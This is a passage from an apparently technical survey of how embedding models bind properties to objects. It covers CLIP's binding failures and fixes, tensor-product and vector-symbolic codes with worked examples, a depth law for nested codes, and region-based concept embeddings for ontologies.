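| COCO spatial | Location and relations | 48.9 | 46.1 | 72.4 | 50 |
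| Visual Genome spatial | Location and relations | 51.5 | 47.2 | 67.0 | 50 |
| NegBench, COCO | Negation | 41.5 | 31.4 | 48.6 | 25 |
| NegBench, VOC | Negation | 37.9 | 26.5 | 49.0 | 25 |

The similarity map beats CLIP on every row, most clearly on spatial relations. Its results on binding are more mixed. It still fails on most of CLEVR-bind, and NegCLIP does better on VG-Attribution, where the wrong captions closely resemble those NegCLIP was trained on. Accuracy in ordinary classification also falls, from 67.7% to 43.7% on a set of 102 kinds of flower, but only from 82.6% to 79.2% on a broader set of objects.

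These results show that CLIP computes useful information that its usual score doesn't use, but they don't establish that one vector is too few, since the new method also has its own training data and a learned score. Kang and colleagues did fine-tune ordinary CLIP on one of their training sets, and its accuracy on WhatsUp stayed near chance. But they also predicted that reprojecting CLIP's vectors could not fix the problem, which was wrong for binding.

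### CLIP's vectors do contain the binding

If CLIP gave a scene with a red car and a blue dog the same vector as a scene with a blue car and a red dog, no later calculation could tell the two apart. Koishigarina and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on vectors from a frozen network. One probe, for example, predicts the colour of the cube from the vector of a whole scene. The test scenes combined objects and attributes in ways that were absent from the probe's training data.

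The probes were right at least 95% of the time on pictures and 99% on texts in all three datasets where CLIP had done little better than guess between captions. Chance was 12% in two datasets and 25% in the third. As a control, the researchers trained encoders to detect which attributes were present without linking them to objects. Probes on those encoders reached 66% for pictures and 85% for texts. So some of the accuracy on texts may not depend on binding, but CLIP's vectors clearly contain more than which attributes are present.

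A visual search task supports this for pictures. Each picture contained many green spheres and red cubes, and half of the pictures also contained one red sphere, so a list of the colours and shapes present would be the same with or without it. A linear classifier on CLIP's picture vectors detected the red sphere more than 80% of the time with up to 35 objects, while the usual method of matching pictures to captions performed at chance. But when a probe had to name the colour of a particular object, accuracy on pictures fell from about 90% with two objects to about 60% with many.

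The binding is therefore in both sets of vectors, but pictures and texts seem to store it in different directions. Koishigarina and colleagues corrected this by multiplying every text vector by one matrix A before taking the inner product:

score = i · (A t)

They trained A with swapped captions as wrong answers and left both encoders unchanged. Accuracy at choosing the right caption rose from 58% to 95% on new pictures of shapes, from 53% to 97% on one set of animals, and from 50% to 94% on the other. The corrected model still compares one vector for the picture with one for the text using an inner product, so that format allows binding in these scenes.

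Accuracy improved less on real photographs. On the swapped captions in SugarCrepe, a benchmark of photographs with fluent but wrong captions, it rose from 62% to 74%, close to NegCLIP's 75%. The matrix also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

*TIE* (2026), which studies CLIP's text encoder to improve image generators, found a similar mismatch between what the encoder computes and what the distances between its word vectors show. Those distances barely separated adjective-noun pairs that belong together from pairs that don't. Attention in the encoder's first layer, which controls how much one word's vector draws on another's, separated them almost perfectly. Much of that signal came from how far apart the words were in the text, and only a modest part remained after correcting for this. In captions like "a red car", an encoder can often match adjectives to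 nouns by linking neighbouring words.

### A sum of objects, and a rule that doesn't carry over

Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026), in *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, studied how CLIP stores which property belongs to which object. They estimated a vector for each kind of object, such as a red cube, by averaging the vectors of all scenes that contained it. Adding the vectors of two objects accounted for 90% of the variation in CLIP's text vectors and 75% to 78% in its image vectors, compared with about 47% for untrained networks.

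Subtracting one of these object vectors from a scene's vector and adding another gave a vector close to that of the scene with the first object replaced by the second. When Uselis and colleagues subtracted only the average vectors for colours and shapes from the vectors for pictures, the accuracy of probes for single properties fell from 94% to 5%, but the accuracy of probes for whole objects fell only from 96% to 85%. So a red cube has its own vector in addition to the vectors for red and cube.

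The superposition lemma describes CLIP's vectors fairly well, since a scene's vector is roughly the sum of its objects' vectors. But the impossibility argument fails for CLIP because the binding lemma also requires each object's vector to be a sum of vectors for its properties, which is only partly true. If the vector for "red car" has a component that can't be split into "red" and "car", adding object vectors doesn't lose which property belongs to which object.

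CLIP may not have a general rule for making object vectors. Uselis and colleagues trained small networks to predict CLIP's vector for a scene from a list of its properties, then tested them on colour-shape combinations left out of training. The predicted vectors usually showed which colours and shapes were present. For pictures, however, the vectors matched the right objects less than 20% of the time, even with a wide network trained on most combinations. Methods based on decision trees did no better.

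CLIP seems to build many of its object vectors case by case. If the image and text encoders do this separately, their vectors for a new combination are unlikely to match, which may explain why CLIP binds properties to objects within images and within texts but not across the two. The single matrix that worked well for Koishigarina and colleagues doesn't contradict this, because they describe that experiment as a test of binding, not of generalization to new combinations.

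Uselis and colleagues tested whether dual encoders can learn a general rule by training small ones from scratch on artificial scenes of up to two objects. Both encoders received lists of symbols, and the test scenes contained only objects absent from training. With 400 possible objects, the models needed training on about half of them to bind new ones reliably. With 2,500 or more, about 30% was enough. With 125,000, accuracy jumped from below chance to nearly perfect as the share of objects included in training rose from 30% to 40%.

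The successful models had learned something close to multiplication. This can be illustrated with the word vectors from earlier. If × multiplies matching entries, then

red × car + blue × dog = (2, −1) + (1, 2) = (3, 1)

blue × car + red × dog = (2, 1) + (1, −2) = (3, −1)

The two scenes now have different vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, and the same rule gives a vector for any new pair of colour and object. The formula that best fitted the trained models was slightly different. It multiplied the properties of both objects, using separate vectors for the first and second object, and added the result to the usual sum. Across about 500 models, models that fitted this formula better also tended to bind new objects better. When fitted to CLIP, the same formula identified almost no objects correctly.

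All of the main experiments used synthetic data. In further tests, encoders trained directly on pixels, including noisy pictures and partly hidden objects, gave similar results. But nobody has yet shown that a dual encoder learns such a rule from ordinary captioned photographs.

### What an arrangement of vectors allows

Lo answers the impossibility claim with a proof that arrangements exist that meet two requirements. First, each picture's own caption must score higher than the caption of any other scene, including swapped captions, by at least some fixed amount. Second, the names of objects in the picture must score higher than the names of absent objects. Both can hold for all scenes of up to k objects if the vectors have at least 2k dimensions. CLIP's smaller versions use 512 dimensions, which would allow scenes of up to 256 objects.

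The construction first places the object names so that a flat surface can separate any small group of them from the rest. Every scene then has a region of vectors that rank the present objects above the absent ones. The second step gives each scene's caption its own point in that region and places the picture at the same point. A picture's similarity is then 1 to its own caption and less than 1 to any other caption.

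This works like a lookup table. It shows that the vectors exist, but not that a network could learn them, and the differences between scores might be tiny. Lo also leaves out the requirement that pictures of the same object stay similar when its colour changes, and lists as an open problem whether including this requirement could bring back a conflict. The proof does show that claiming impossibility requires a further assumption, such as adding word vectors.

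One natural assumption is that a text encoder should keep captions with similar wording close together. Lo turns this into a limit on binding. Take a neutral caption that lists the same words without pairing them, such as "a photo of a car and a dog, red and blue", and let n be its vector. Suppose the right caption t and the swapped caption t′ both have a cosine similarity of at least 1 − δ to n. For unit vectors,

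‖t − n‖² = 2 − 2(t · n) ≤ 2δ

so t is within √(2δ) of n, and so is t′. The distance between the two captions is then at most 2√(2δ). Because the picture's vector has length 1, the binding margin can't be larger than that distance:

M ≤ ‖t − t′‖ ≤ 2√(2δ)

No amount of training or extra dimensions can change this as long as δ stays the same.

Lo measured how close the text encoders of 18 models come to the limit, using 675 pairs of captions about two coloured objects. In one of the original CLIP models, the average distance between a caption and its swap was 0.24, about 25% of the limit of 0.94. All 18 models fell between 25% and 35%, with NegCLIP the highest. So these encoders could move swapped captions much further apart without moving either further from the neutral caption. The measurement covers only colours and one wording of the neutral caption.

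The distance between the right and wrong captions does seem to matter on real photographs. Lo compared this distance with accuracy on SugarCrepe for 14 models.

| Change in the wrong caption | Average distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped | 0.27 | 65% |
| Two attributes swapped | 0.31 | 68% |
| Relation replaced | 0.34 | 70% |
| Attribute replaced | 0.41 | 83% |
| Object replaced | 0.49 | 93% |

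The correlation is 0.99, but it is calculated from only five averages. Individual captions show the same trend. Models were right 58% of the time in the tenth of cases where the two captions were closest, and 93% of the time in the tenth where they were furthest apart. A large distance makes a correct choice possible but doesn't guarantee it, because the picture's vector also has to point in the right direction.

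### What training rewards

Lo argues that encoders don't use all this room because contrastive training barely rewards using it. The proof considers a simplified form of training in which each picture comes with its right caption and one wrong one. If the right caption scores m higher than the wrong one, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)).

Take any model that binds correctly, and make a blind copy of it by averaging its scores over all captions with the same words. The blind copy can't tell a caption from its swap, so its loss on that comparison is log 2, or about 0.69. The original model's loss can't be lower than 0. On comparisons between captions with different words, both models do well. The advantage of binding is therefore at most

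(π + π′) log 2 + e^(−(Δ − 2R))

where π is the share of wrong captions that are deliberate swaps, and π′ is the share that happen to contain the same words by chance. The last term is small if captions with different words are easy to tell apart. Here Δ is the smallest lead the model has over such captions, and R is the largest difference it makes between captions with the same words.

If one wrong caption in a million has the same words as the right one, binding lowers the loss by less than 0.000001, apart from the last term. Even a model that always prefers the swapped caption has only a slightly higher loss, which may help explain why CLIP can score below chance on CLEVR-bind. With unlimited capacity, the model with the lowest loss still binds, but almost any other influence on training can outweigh such a small reduction in loss.

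Lo has not proved the result for the training CLIP uses, which has many wrong captions at once. With 32,767 wrong captions for each picture and the same rate of one in a million, about 3% of pictures in each batch would have a wrong caption with the same words as the correct one. The reward would still be small, but much larger than in the simplified case.

### How much is geometry, objective and data

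For short scenes, vector geometry is at most a minor reason for losing track of which property belongs to which object. One vector can hold the bindings of two objects, CLIP's vectors largely do, and a single matrix is enough to make those bindings usable on simple pictures. Geometry does rule out encoding bindings by adding word vectors, and it limits how far apart swapped captions can be while staying close to neutral ones. It may matter more for complex descriptions, because Lo also proves that in one common family of vector codes the margin shrinks by a constant factor with each level of nesting.

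The training objective explains most of the mismatch between pictures and texts. In the matrix experiment, the encoders stayed fixed, and training on swapped captions was enough to raise accuracy from near chance to about 95%. The problem lies more in which incorrect captions are used than in the loss formula, because the same formula rewards binding once those captions include swaps.

Adding swapped captions to training has limits, though. In an earlier experiment on captioned photographs that Lo reports, accuracy on swapped captions rose from 62% when training included no deliberate swaps to only 70% when every wrong caption was a swap. Higher benchmark scores may also come from something other than binding. In *Where Does Composition Break?*, Gandhi, Olcay and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on the same details, both alone in a short caption and within a longer description. Original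 CLIP lost 2.3% of its accuracy with the longer description. CE-CLIP, another model trained with altered captions, improved the most on SugarCrepe but lost 3.7%. Much of its improvement came from recognising single details better.

The newer encoder SigLIP 2 lost 2.9%. Generative models, which process the picture and the caption together, recognised far more details and mostly lost less. These tests replace a detail with something absent from the picture, so they measure how well a model handles longer captions and don't test swaps directly. Gandhi and colleagues also found that adding objects to a caption makes a change to one of them harder to detect, and the same holds for attributes.

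The training data determine whether binding extends to new combinations. A swapped caption can teach a model that red belongs to this car, but learning a general rule requires many different pairings of colours and objects. In the artificial scenes, learning the rule took between 30% and 50% of all possible objects. Web data are less even, because some combinations are common and others hardly ever appear. For the kitchen, training would need scenes such as a sharp knife on a high shelf with a blunt toy on the floor, and the same scene with the two objects swapped. The captions would need to mention both sharpness and position, which ordinary captions often leave out. A designer who doesn't want to depend on such data can build the multiplication into the representation.

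## Binding symbols to roles with vector products

A code can record which property belongs to which object by multiplying together the vectors for each object's properties, then adding the products. Researchers developed such codes around 1990, decades before dual encoders had trouble with swapped captions. They did so partly to answer critics who doubted that neural networks could represent structured symbols such as sentences, whose meaning depends on how their words are arranged.

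### Tensor products

Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, describes a structure as a set of roles, each with a filler. In a sentence, the roles could be subject and object, and the fillers nouns. For coloured shapes, let the shapes be the roles and the colours the fillers:

red = (1, 2), blue = (3, 1), square = (1, 1), circle = (1, −1)

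The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other and arranges the results in a matrix. For example, red ⊗ square has the rows (1, 1) and (2, 2). The matrix for a scene is the sum of its objects' matrices.

| Scene | Sum of the four vectors | Sum of the two products |
|---|---|---|
| Red square, blue circle | (6, 3) | rows (4, −2) and (3, 1) |
| Blue square, red circle | (6, 3) | rows (4, 2) and (3, −1) |

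The plain sums are the same, but the matrices differ. To read out the colour of the square, the system multiplies the scene's matrix by the vector for square. In the first scene this gives (4 − 2, 3 + 1) = (2, 4). Dividing by square · square, which is 2, gives (1, 2), the vector for red. The same steps with the vector for circle give (3, 1), the vector for blue.

This readout is exact because the vectors for square and circle are at right angles. If two roles have similar vectors, their fillers mix. Suppose square is (1, 0), rectangle is (0.8, 0.6), and the scene contains a red square and a blue rectangle. Reading out the square's colour then gives red + 0.8 × blue. Smolensky proves that exact readout is still possible if the role vectors are linearly independent, so that none is a weighted sum of the others. The system then multiplies by an unbinding vector, here (1, −4/3), whose inner product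 is 1 with square and 0 with rectangle. A space with m dimensions can hold at most m linearly independent roles, and as more are added, the fillers gradually mix.

The designer also has to choose suitable roles. Suppose a kitchen has a knife within reach of a child and a toy within reach of an adult, and the roles are "thing" and "person". The total is

knife ⊗ thing + child ⊗ person + toy ⊗ thing + adult ⊗ person

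which is also the total for a knife within reach of the adult and a toy within reach of the child. Smolensky describes this confusion with pairs of letters, and avoids it by defining an item's role by its neighbour. The knife then fills the role "within reach of the child", and knife ⊗ child + toy ⊗ adult keeps the two kitchens apart.

The main drawback of these products is their size. If each vector has 512 entries, a product of two has 262,144 and a product of three has about 134 million. WithinReach(knife, child) already requires a product of three if the predicate has its own vector, and every further level of nesting multiplies the size by 512.

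### Codes of fixed size

In the early 1990s, Tony Plate developed holographic reduced representations, which compress the product back to the length of the original vectors. The operation is called circular convolution. For vectors a and b with N entries, entry j of the result is

zⱼ = Σₖ bₖ a₍ⱼ₋ₖ₎

where the index j − k wraps around at N. Each entry of z is the sum of one diagonal of the tensor product matrix. Other researchers found different ways to bind vectors without making them longer, and such codes are now known as vector symbolic architectures. Kleyko, Rachkovskij and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey on Hyperdimensional Computing aka Vector Symbolic Architectures, Part I*, describe about a dozen codes, including these four.

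| Code | Entries | Binding | Unbinding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holographic reduced representations | Random real numbers | Circular convolution | Circular correlation, which is approximate |
| Fourier version of the same | Complex numbers of length 1 | Multiply matching entries | Multiply by the complex conjugate |
| Binary spatter codes | 0 and 1 | Exclusive or | Exclusive or |
| Multiply-add-permute | 1 and −1 | Multiply matching entries | Multiply again |

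Multiply-add-permute is the easiest to follow by hand. Real systems use hundreds or thousands of entries, but eight are enough for an example.

| Vector | Entries |
|---|---|
| red | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1, −1 |
| blue | 1, −1, 1, 1, −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| square | 1, 1, −1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1 |
| circle | 1, 1, 1, −1, −1, −1, 1, −1 |
| scene = red × square + blue × circle | 2, 0, 0, −2, 2, 0, 2, 0 |
| scene × square | 2, 0, 0, −2, −2, 0, −2, 0 |

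To find the colour of the square, the system multiplies the scene by square, as in the last row. Since square × square is a vector of 1s, this turns red × square back into red. The other object, blue × circle, becomes square × blue × circle, which matches no stored word and acts as noise. The system then cleans up the result by comparing it with every stored word and returning the closest. The inner products are 8 for red, 4 for square, 4 for circle and 0 for blue, so the answer is red. For the scene with a blue square and a red circle, the same steps give 8 for blue and 0 for red.

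Variables are bound to values in the same way. Gayler's 2003 paper *Vector Symbolic Architectures answer Jackendoff's challenges for cognitive neuroscience* multiplies a vector for the variable by a vector for its value, then multiplies by the variable again to recover the value. But this multiplication ignores order, so knife × child equals child × knife, and the product alone can't distinguish a knife within reach of a child from a child within reach of a knife. The usual remedies are to bind each argument to its own role vector or to shuffle the entries of one argument's vector in a fixed way before multiplying.

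### How much one vector can hold

These codes work because the number of nearly perpendicular directions in a space grows exponentially with its dimension N, even though only N directions can be exactly perpendicular. Two random vectors of 1s and −1s typically have a cosine similarity of about 1/√N, so a designer can give every word a random vector and expect little overlap.

But the small overlaps add up as a vector holds more pairs. When the system unbinds one of k pairs, the inner product with the right word is N, plus or minus about √((k − 1)N) from the other pairs. A wrong word scores about 0, plus or minus √(kN). With 512 dimensions and ten pairs, the right word scores about 512, a typical wrong word scores within about 72 of zero, and the highest of 999 wrong words usually reaches only about 230. With 50 pairs, the highest wrong word reaches about 520, so clean-up fails roughly half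 the time.

The highest score among V wrong words grows roughly as √(2kN ln V). To keep this score below N, the dimension N must grow in proportion to k ln V. The number of pairs, k, therefore limits capacity much more than vocabulary size does. *A comparison of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2020) describes the same relationship, which Plate derived for holographic reduced representations. At the same accuracy, the vocabulary can grow exponentially with the dimension. Mirus, Stewart and Conradt (2020), in *Analyzing the Capacity of Distributed Vector Representations to Encode Spatial Information*, also found a limit on how many concepts one vector can hold, both for simple sums and for codes that include positions in space.

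A guarantee for every possible scene requires more dimensions than good average performance does. For k objects with one attribute each, Lo gives a sufficient dimension that grows as k² log(MK), where M is the number of possible objects and K the number of attributes. The k² factor comes from the worst case, in which all the noise terms add up in the same direction.

### Nesting and the depth law

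Binding produces a vector of the same length as its inputs, so a whole structure can fill a role in a larger one. For example, the vector for "the knife is on the shelf" can fill the object role in "the adult knows". The algebra doesn't limit how deep this nesting can go, but each added level makes the innermost details harder to detect.

Lo calculates how much harder. The calculation uses a tree in which every non-leaf node has b children and the leaves are D levels below the root. Each leaf has a random vector of length 1. Every other node multiplies each child's vector by a role vector of 1s and −1s for that child's position, adds the results and scales the sum to length 1. The margin is 1 − cos(c, c′), where c is the root's vector before two leaves are swapped and c′ is its vector afterwards.

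Consider one node with children z₁, …, z_b, which become z₁′, …, z_b′ after the swap. Let G be the sum of 1 − zⱼ · zⱼ′ over all children, so that G measures the total change. Assume for now that vectors bound to different roles are exactly at right angles. Multiplying two vectors by the same role leaves their inner product unchanged, so if P and P′ are the node's sums before scaling,

P · P′ = Σⱼ zⱼ · zⱼ′ = b − G

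‖P‖² = ‖P′‖² = b

The cosine similarity of the two sums is (b − G)/b, so the node changes by G/b. Swapping two leaves under one parent replaces both with vectors at right angles to the originals. That makes G equal to 2, and the parent changes by 2/b. At each of the D − 1 levels above, only one child has changed, so the change is divided by b again:

margin = 2/b^D

Replacing a single leaf gives 1/b^D. Swapping leaves from different branches again gives 2/b^D, because the two smaller changes add up at the root. With two children per node, the margin for a swap is 1 at depth 1, 0.5 at depth 2 and 0.125 at depth 4.

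In a real space the vectors are only nearly at right angles, with overlaps of about 1/√N. Lo estimates the maximum resolvable depth as log N / (2 log b), roughly where the margin falls to the size of these overlaps. At 512 dimensions, the size of CLIP's smaller versions, this gives 4.5 levels for b = 2 and 2.8 for b = 3. With a stricter threshold of 10/√N, or 0.44, the limits drop to two levels and one. Each extra level requires b² times as many dimensions. Lo points out that sentences in ordinary language are often nested about this deeply.

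The exact figure depends on how noisy the readout is. If a system could compare an exact vector with the complete codes of both structures, any positive margin would be enough to choose the right one.

The law is fully proved only for the case with exact right angles. For finite dimensions, Lo's proof that the margin stays close to 2/b^D when each level has its own role vectors still depends on one open estimate. The proof needs each vector's size to stay spread over many entries instead of concentrating in a few. Lo shows that this holds on average at any depth, but not yet that it holds with high probability for individual vectors. Simulations agree with the law. At 65,536 dimensions, the margin multiplied by b^D was within 0.014 of 2, except for swaps that shared role vectors made undetectable.

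Those swaps are a problem that more dimensions can't fix. Suppose the same two roles, r₁ and r₂, are used at both levels of the pairs (knife, child) and (toy, adult). Without scaling, the root is

r₁ × (r₁ × knife + r₂ × child) + r₂ × (r₁ × toy + r₂ × adult) = knife + adult + r₁ × r₂ × (child + toy)

Swapping the child with the toy, or the knife with the adult, changes nothing. Using new role vectors at each level solves this.

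The depth law applies only to codes that bind and add recursively in this way. An unrestricted encoder could use a lookup table to assign a separate vector to each caption in a finite set of nested captions. Systems that use recursive codes can also avoid the limit by storing parts separately. Plate's chunking method gives a substructure its own entry in the vocabulary. The system unbinds a noisy version of the substructure, replaces it with the exact stored copy and continues. Chunking makes deep structures workable, but the representation then consists of both a vector and a memory.

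### From pictures to vector codes: Raven's matrices

The calculations so far take the vectors for red and square as given. Hersche, Zeqiri and colleagues (2022), in *A Neuro-vector-symbolic Architecture for Solving Raven's Progressive Matrices*, trained a network to produce such vectors from pictures. A Raven's matrix is a three-by-three grid of panels containing geometric shapes, with the ninth panel missing. The solver has to work out the rules that govern the rows and pick the missing panel from several candidates (eight in the datasets used here). One rule might be that the third panel in a row has as many shapes as the first two combined.

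Hersche and colleagues assigned a random 512-dimensional vector to each of 5 shapes, 6 sizes, 10 colours and 22 positions. Multiplying one vector of each kind gives a vector for one object, and the 6,600 possible products form a dictionary that stayed fixed during training. An image network, ResNet-18, learned to turn each panel into a vector close to the sum of the dictionary entries for its objects. The system compares that vector with all 6,600 entries and converts the similarities into probabilities for each attribute.

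The reasoning part converts these probabilities into a second vector code. It represents a number v by binding a base vector e to itself v times, written eᵛ, so binding two of these vectors adds their numbers (e² × e³ = e⁵). To test the addition rule, the system binds the vectors for the first two panels of a row and checks whether the result matches the third. Hersche and colleagues wrote the rules by hand, and this part needs no training.

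The main version of the system learned from the correct answer to each puzzle and the true rule for each attribute. It received no labels for individual shapes, but its image network had already learned from a large collection of labelled photographs. Hersche and colleagues trained a separate network for each of the seven panel layouts and gave the reasoning part the layout of each puzzle. In another version, they trained the image network with the type, size, colour and position of every shape.

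The table shows percent accuracy on two sets of computer-generated puzzles, RAVEN and I-RAVEN. In RAVEN, a solver can often find the correct answer from the answer choices alone. I-RAVEN fixes this flaw by using different answer choices for the same puzzles.

| System | RAVEN | I-RAVEN |
|---|---|---|
| Vector system, trained on answers and rules | 87.7 | 88.1 |
| Vector system, trained with labels for every shape | 98.5 | 99.0 |
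| SCL, a neural network | 87.2 | 84.3 |
| DCNet, a neural network | 93.6 | 49.4 |
| PrAE, a network with symbolic search | 60.3 | 71.1 |
| People | 84.4 | not tested |

When Hersche and colleagues supplied the true attributes directly, most of the errors disappeared, which suggests that perception caused more of them than the vector calculations did. The reasoning part then solved between 97% and 99.6% of puzzles in three of the layouts with the most shapes. In the layout with up to nine shapes per panel, it took about an hour for 2,000 puzzles, while a full search through all possible rules took almost 11 days and was about as accurate. In the other two layouts, the full search was faster, taking one or two minutes compared with 12 to 19 for the vector calculations.

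This is still not a fully unified representation, because the system converts the image network's vectors to probabilities and then to a different code before it reasons. In a simpler task, Hersche and colleagues did use the network's vectors directly for reasoning. If A is a small square, B is a large pentagon in the same place, and C is a small square somewhere else, then A × B × C should be the vector for a large pentagon in C's place. The place that A and B share cancels out, as does the small square that A and C share. With one shape per panel, this method solved all 6,000 test problems.

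### What the algebra leaves to perception

The algebra can compute the vector for an object that the system has never encountered. If entries are 1 or −1, then

(red × circle) × (blue × square) × (red × square) = blue × circle

so three familiar objects are enough to determine a fourth. Lo simulated a learner that received exact product codes for some pairs of 40 objects and 40 attributes. It matched new pairs to the right descriptions every time, provided that each object and attribute had appeared somewhere in training.

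A network that has to produce the codes from pictures doesn't automatically gain this ability. Hersche and colleagues trained the image network on panels with a single shape, leaving out certain combinations of attributes, and then tested it on those combinations. Accuracy was 0% for all six pairs of attributes tested. The dictionary contained the right vectors, but the network never produced them. The product makes this difficult because the vector for a blue circle is nearly at right angles to the vectors for a blue square and a red circle, so producing a vector close to either of those doesn't help with the new object. Training also pushes the network's output away from every dictionary entry except the correct ones, and the entries for the missing combinations are never correct during training.

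The network handled new combinations of familiar objects much better than new objects. After training on panels with one or two shapes in a two-by-two grid, it identified everything correctly in 97% of panels with three or four. It therefore generalizes when it adds object vectors to represent fuller scenes, but not when it multiplies attributes to represent new objects.

Hersche and colleagues also tried an object code that binds each attribute to a key and adds the results:

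object = colour × red + shape × circle + …

Two red objects now have similar vectors whatever their shapes. The training was also changed so that similar sizes and similar colours had similar vectors. Accuracy on the missing combinations rose to 72% for colour with type, but only to between 15% and 35% for three other pairs, and it stayed at 0% for the remaining two. When a scene has more than one object, this code also does not preserve which property belongs to which object, unless each object is first bound to something specific to it, such as its position.

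With a fixed code, the designer has to decide in advance which attributes exist, and the network has to be trained to connect each one to pictures. The vector for red is random, so nothing in the algebra links it to the colour. This is the grounding problem Harnad described. In the kitchen example, the designer would need vectors for Sharp and WithinReach, and training examples that teach the network when to produce them. A network might instead learn a product-like rule from data, as small dual encoders did on artificial scenes in the 2026 experiments by Uselis and colleagues.

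Product codes also don't represent entailment. Every sharp knife is a knife, but the vector sharp × knife is nearly at right angles to knife, so their similarity doesn't reflect this. A code that adds keyed attributes places the two closer together, but cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't show which one entails the other.

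## Concepts as regions: hierarchy, conjunction and negation

A region represents a concept better than a point does. A point has a position but no extent, so it can't show that "knife" covers more things than "bread knife". If concepts are regions and objects are points, an object falls under a concept when its point lies inside the concept's region. "Every knife is sharp" then means that the region for Knife lies inside the region for Sharp. Containment can represent entailment because one region can lie inside another without the reverse being true. The objects that are both sharp and within reach are those whose points lie in the intersection of the regions for Sharp and Within Reach.

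### Conceptual spaces and convexity

The philosopher Peter Gärdenfors developed the best-known theory of this kind in his book *Conceptual Spaces* (2000). The dimensions of these spaces are qualities by which people compare things, such as temperature, weight or brightness. Gärdenfors claims that natural properties are convex regions, meaning that a region containing two points also contains every point between them. If two shades are both red, so is any shade between them. A richer concept such as "knife" combines regions for properties such as shape, size and material.

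One argument for convexity starts from prototypes. Suppose people classify a thing x under whichever prototype is closest. Then x counts as p and not q when ‖x − p‖² < ‖x − q‖², which simplifies to

2x · (q − p) < ‖q‖² − ‖p‖²

This describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface. The region for p is the intersection of several half-spaces, which is always convex.

The claim covers natural properties, not every predicate that someone can define. The "or" in the kitchen definition, for example, joins two boxes into a shape that isn't convex. Suppose each object has three coordinates from 0 to 1, for heat, sharpness and closeness to the child, and a property holds when its coordinate is at least 0.6. Hot is then a box, and so is "Sharp and WithinReach". The stove at (1, 0, 1) and the knife at the table's edge at (0, 1, 1) are both dangerous. A warm butter knife might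 lie halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5, 1), but it is neither hot nor sharp enough to count.

Filling in the gap counts some safe objects as dangerous. The smallest box around both parts is the entire space, including the toy. The smallest convex region around them leaves out the toy and the knife on the high shelf, but it includes the warm butter knife. So a convex region for Dangerous can satisfy "everything hot is dangerous" and "everything sharp and within reach is dangerous", but not "nothing else is dangerous". A designer can satisfy all three by storing Dangerous as two regions, one for each cause.

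### Which shapes keep which operations

A family of shapes suits a logical operation if applying the operation to members of the family always gives another member.

| Shape | And (intersection) | Or (union) | Not (complement) | Example in a plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | no | no | no | Two overlapping discs share a lens, which isn't a disc |
| Box | yes | no | no | Two overlapping rectangles share a rectangle but may form a cross together |
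| Half-space | no | no | yes, apart from the boundary | Two half-planes usually overlap in a wedge |
| Convex cone | yes | no | no, but it has a substitute | Two wedges with the same tip share a narrower wedge |

The substitute for a cone's complement is its polar cone, which contains every vector at an angle of at least 90° to everything in the original:

not C = {x : x · y ≤ 0 for every y in C}

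Bourgaux, Guimarães and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Base Embeddings*, describe a method that uses only axis-aligned cones. On each axis, such a cone allows zero alone, the non-negative half, the non-positive half or the whole axis. Taking the polar cone swaps the two halves and swaps zero with the whole axis, so doing it twice restores the original. The method defines "A or B" as "not (not A and not B)", which also gives an axis-aligned cone.

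Each half-axis can stand for one complete interpretation, so the eight satisfying interpretations of the kitchen definition fit into four dimensions. Suppose one half-axis stands for a cold, sharp object within reach, and half of another axis for a cold, sharp object out of reach. A vector between the two is in the cone for Sharp, but in neither the cone for WithinReach nor its polar cone. It represents a sharp object that may or may not be within reach. *Neuro-Symbolic RDF and Description Logic Reasoners* (2023) calls the results partial models, and lists whether cones can also represent relations as an open question. Like the map with one axis per interpretation, this method soon needs too many dimensions.

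A related design replaces cones with flat subspaces through the origin, but the distributive law of ordinary logic, which makes "A and (B or C)" equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)", no longer holds. If Hot is the horizontal axis of a plane, Sharp is the vertical axis and WithinReach is a diagonal line, then "Hot or Sharp" is the whole plane, because that is the smallest subspace containing both axes. "WithinReach and (Hot or Sharp)" is therefore the diagonal. But the diagonal meets each axis only at the origin, so "(WithinReach and Hot) or (WithinReach and Sharp)" is only the origin.

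### Which ontologies fit into convex regions

An ontology is a set of statements about concepts and relations, usually written in a language called a description logic. The description logic ELH has "and" and "some", as in "everything that has some blade is sharp". It can also state that one relation implies another or that two concepts exclude each other, but it has no "or" and no general "not". ELH can therefore express "everything hot is dangerous" and "everything sharp and within reach is dangerous". It can't express the other half of the definition, "everything dangerous is either hot or both sharp and within reach", because that needs "or".

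A geometric model of an ontology is strongly faithful if everything that holds in the model follows from the ontology, and weakly faithful if everything that holds in the model is consistent with the ontology. Lacerda, Ozaki and Guimarães (2023) prove in *Strong Faithfulness for ELH Ontology Embeddings* that every ELH ontology has a strongly faithful model, even in one dimension, if the regions can have any shape. If the regions must be convex, one dimension is not enough. Suppose an ontology describes one object that is hot, sharp and within reach, another known only to be hot, a third known only to be sharp and a fourth known only to be within reach. On a line, the convex regions for the three properties are intervals that share a point, so the interval that reaches furthest left and the one that reaches furthest right together cover the remaining interval. The object known only to have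 the remaining property must then also have one of the other two, which doesn't follow from the ontology.

More dimensions solve this for ELH ontologies in normal form, which breaks long statements into short ones. Lacerda and colleagues start from a finite set of sample objects in which exactly the entailed statements hold. Each object becomes a list of 0s and 1s, with an entry for every object name, every concept, and every pairing of a relation with an object. The region for Sharp is the smallest convex region containing the lists of all sharp objects. It contains no other object's list, because a mixture of different lists always has an entry strictly between 0 and 1. Lacerda and colleagues describe this result as the foundation of an implementation called FaithEL.

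Convexity causes other problems outside that language. By a 1923 theorem of Eduard Helly, if every d + 1 regions in a collection of convex regions in d dimensions share a point, then all the regions do. If concepts are convex regions in a plane, an ontology therefore can't exclude a combination of four concepts while allowing every combination of three of them. In 512 dimensions, this limit affects only combinations of more than 513 concepts, so it hardly matters for rules like the kitchen ones.

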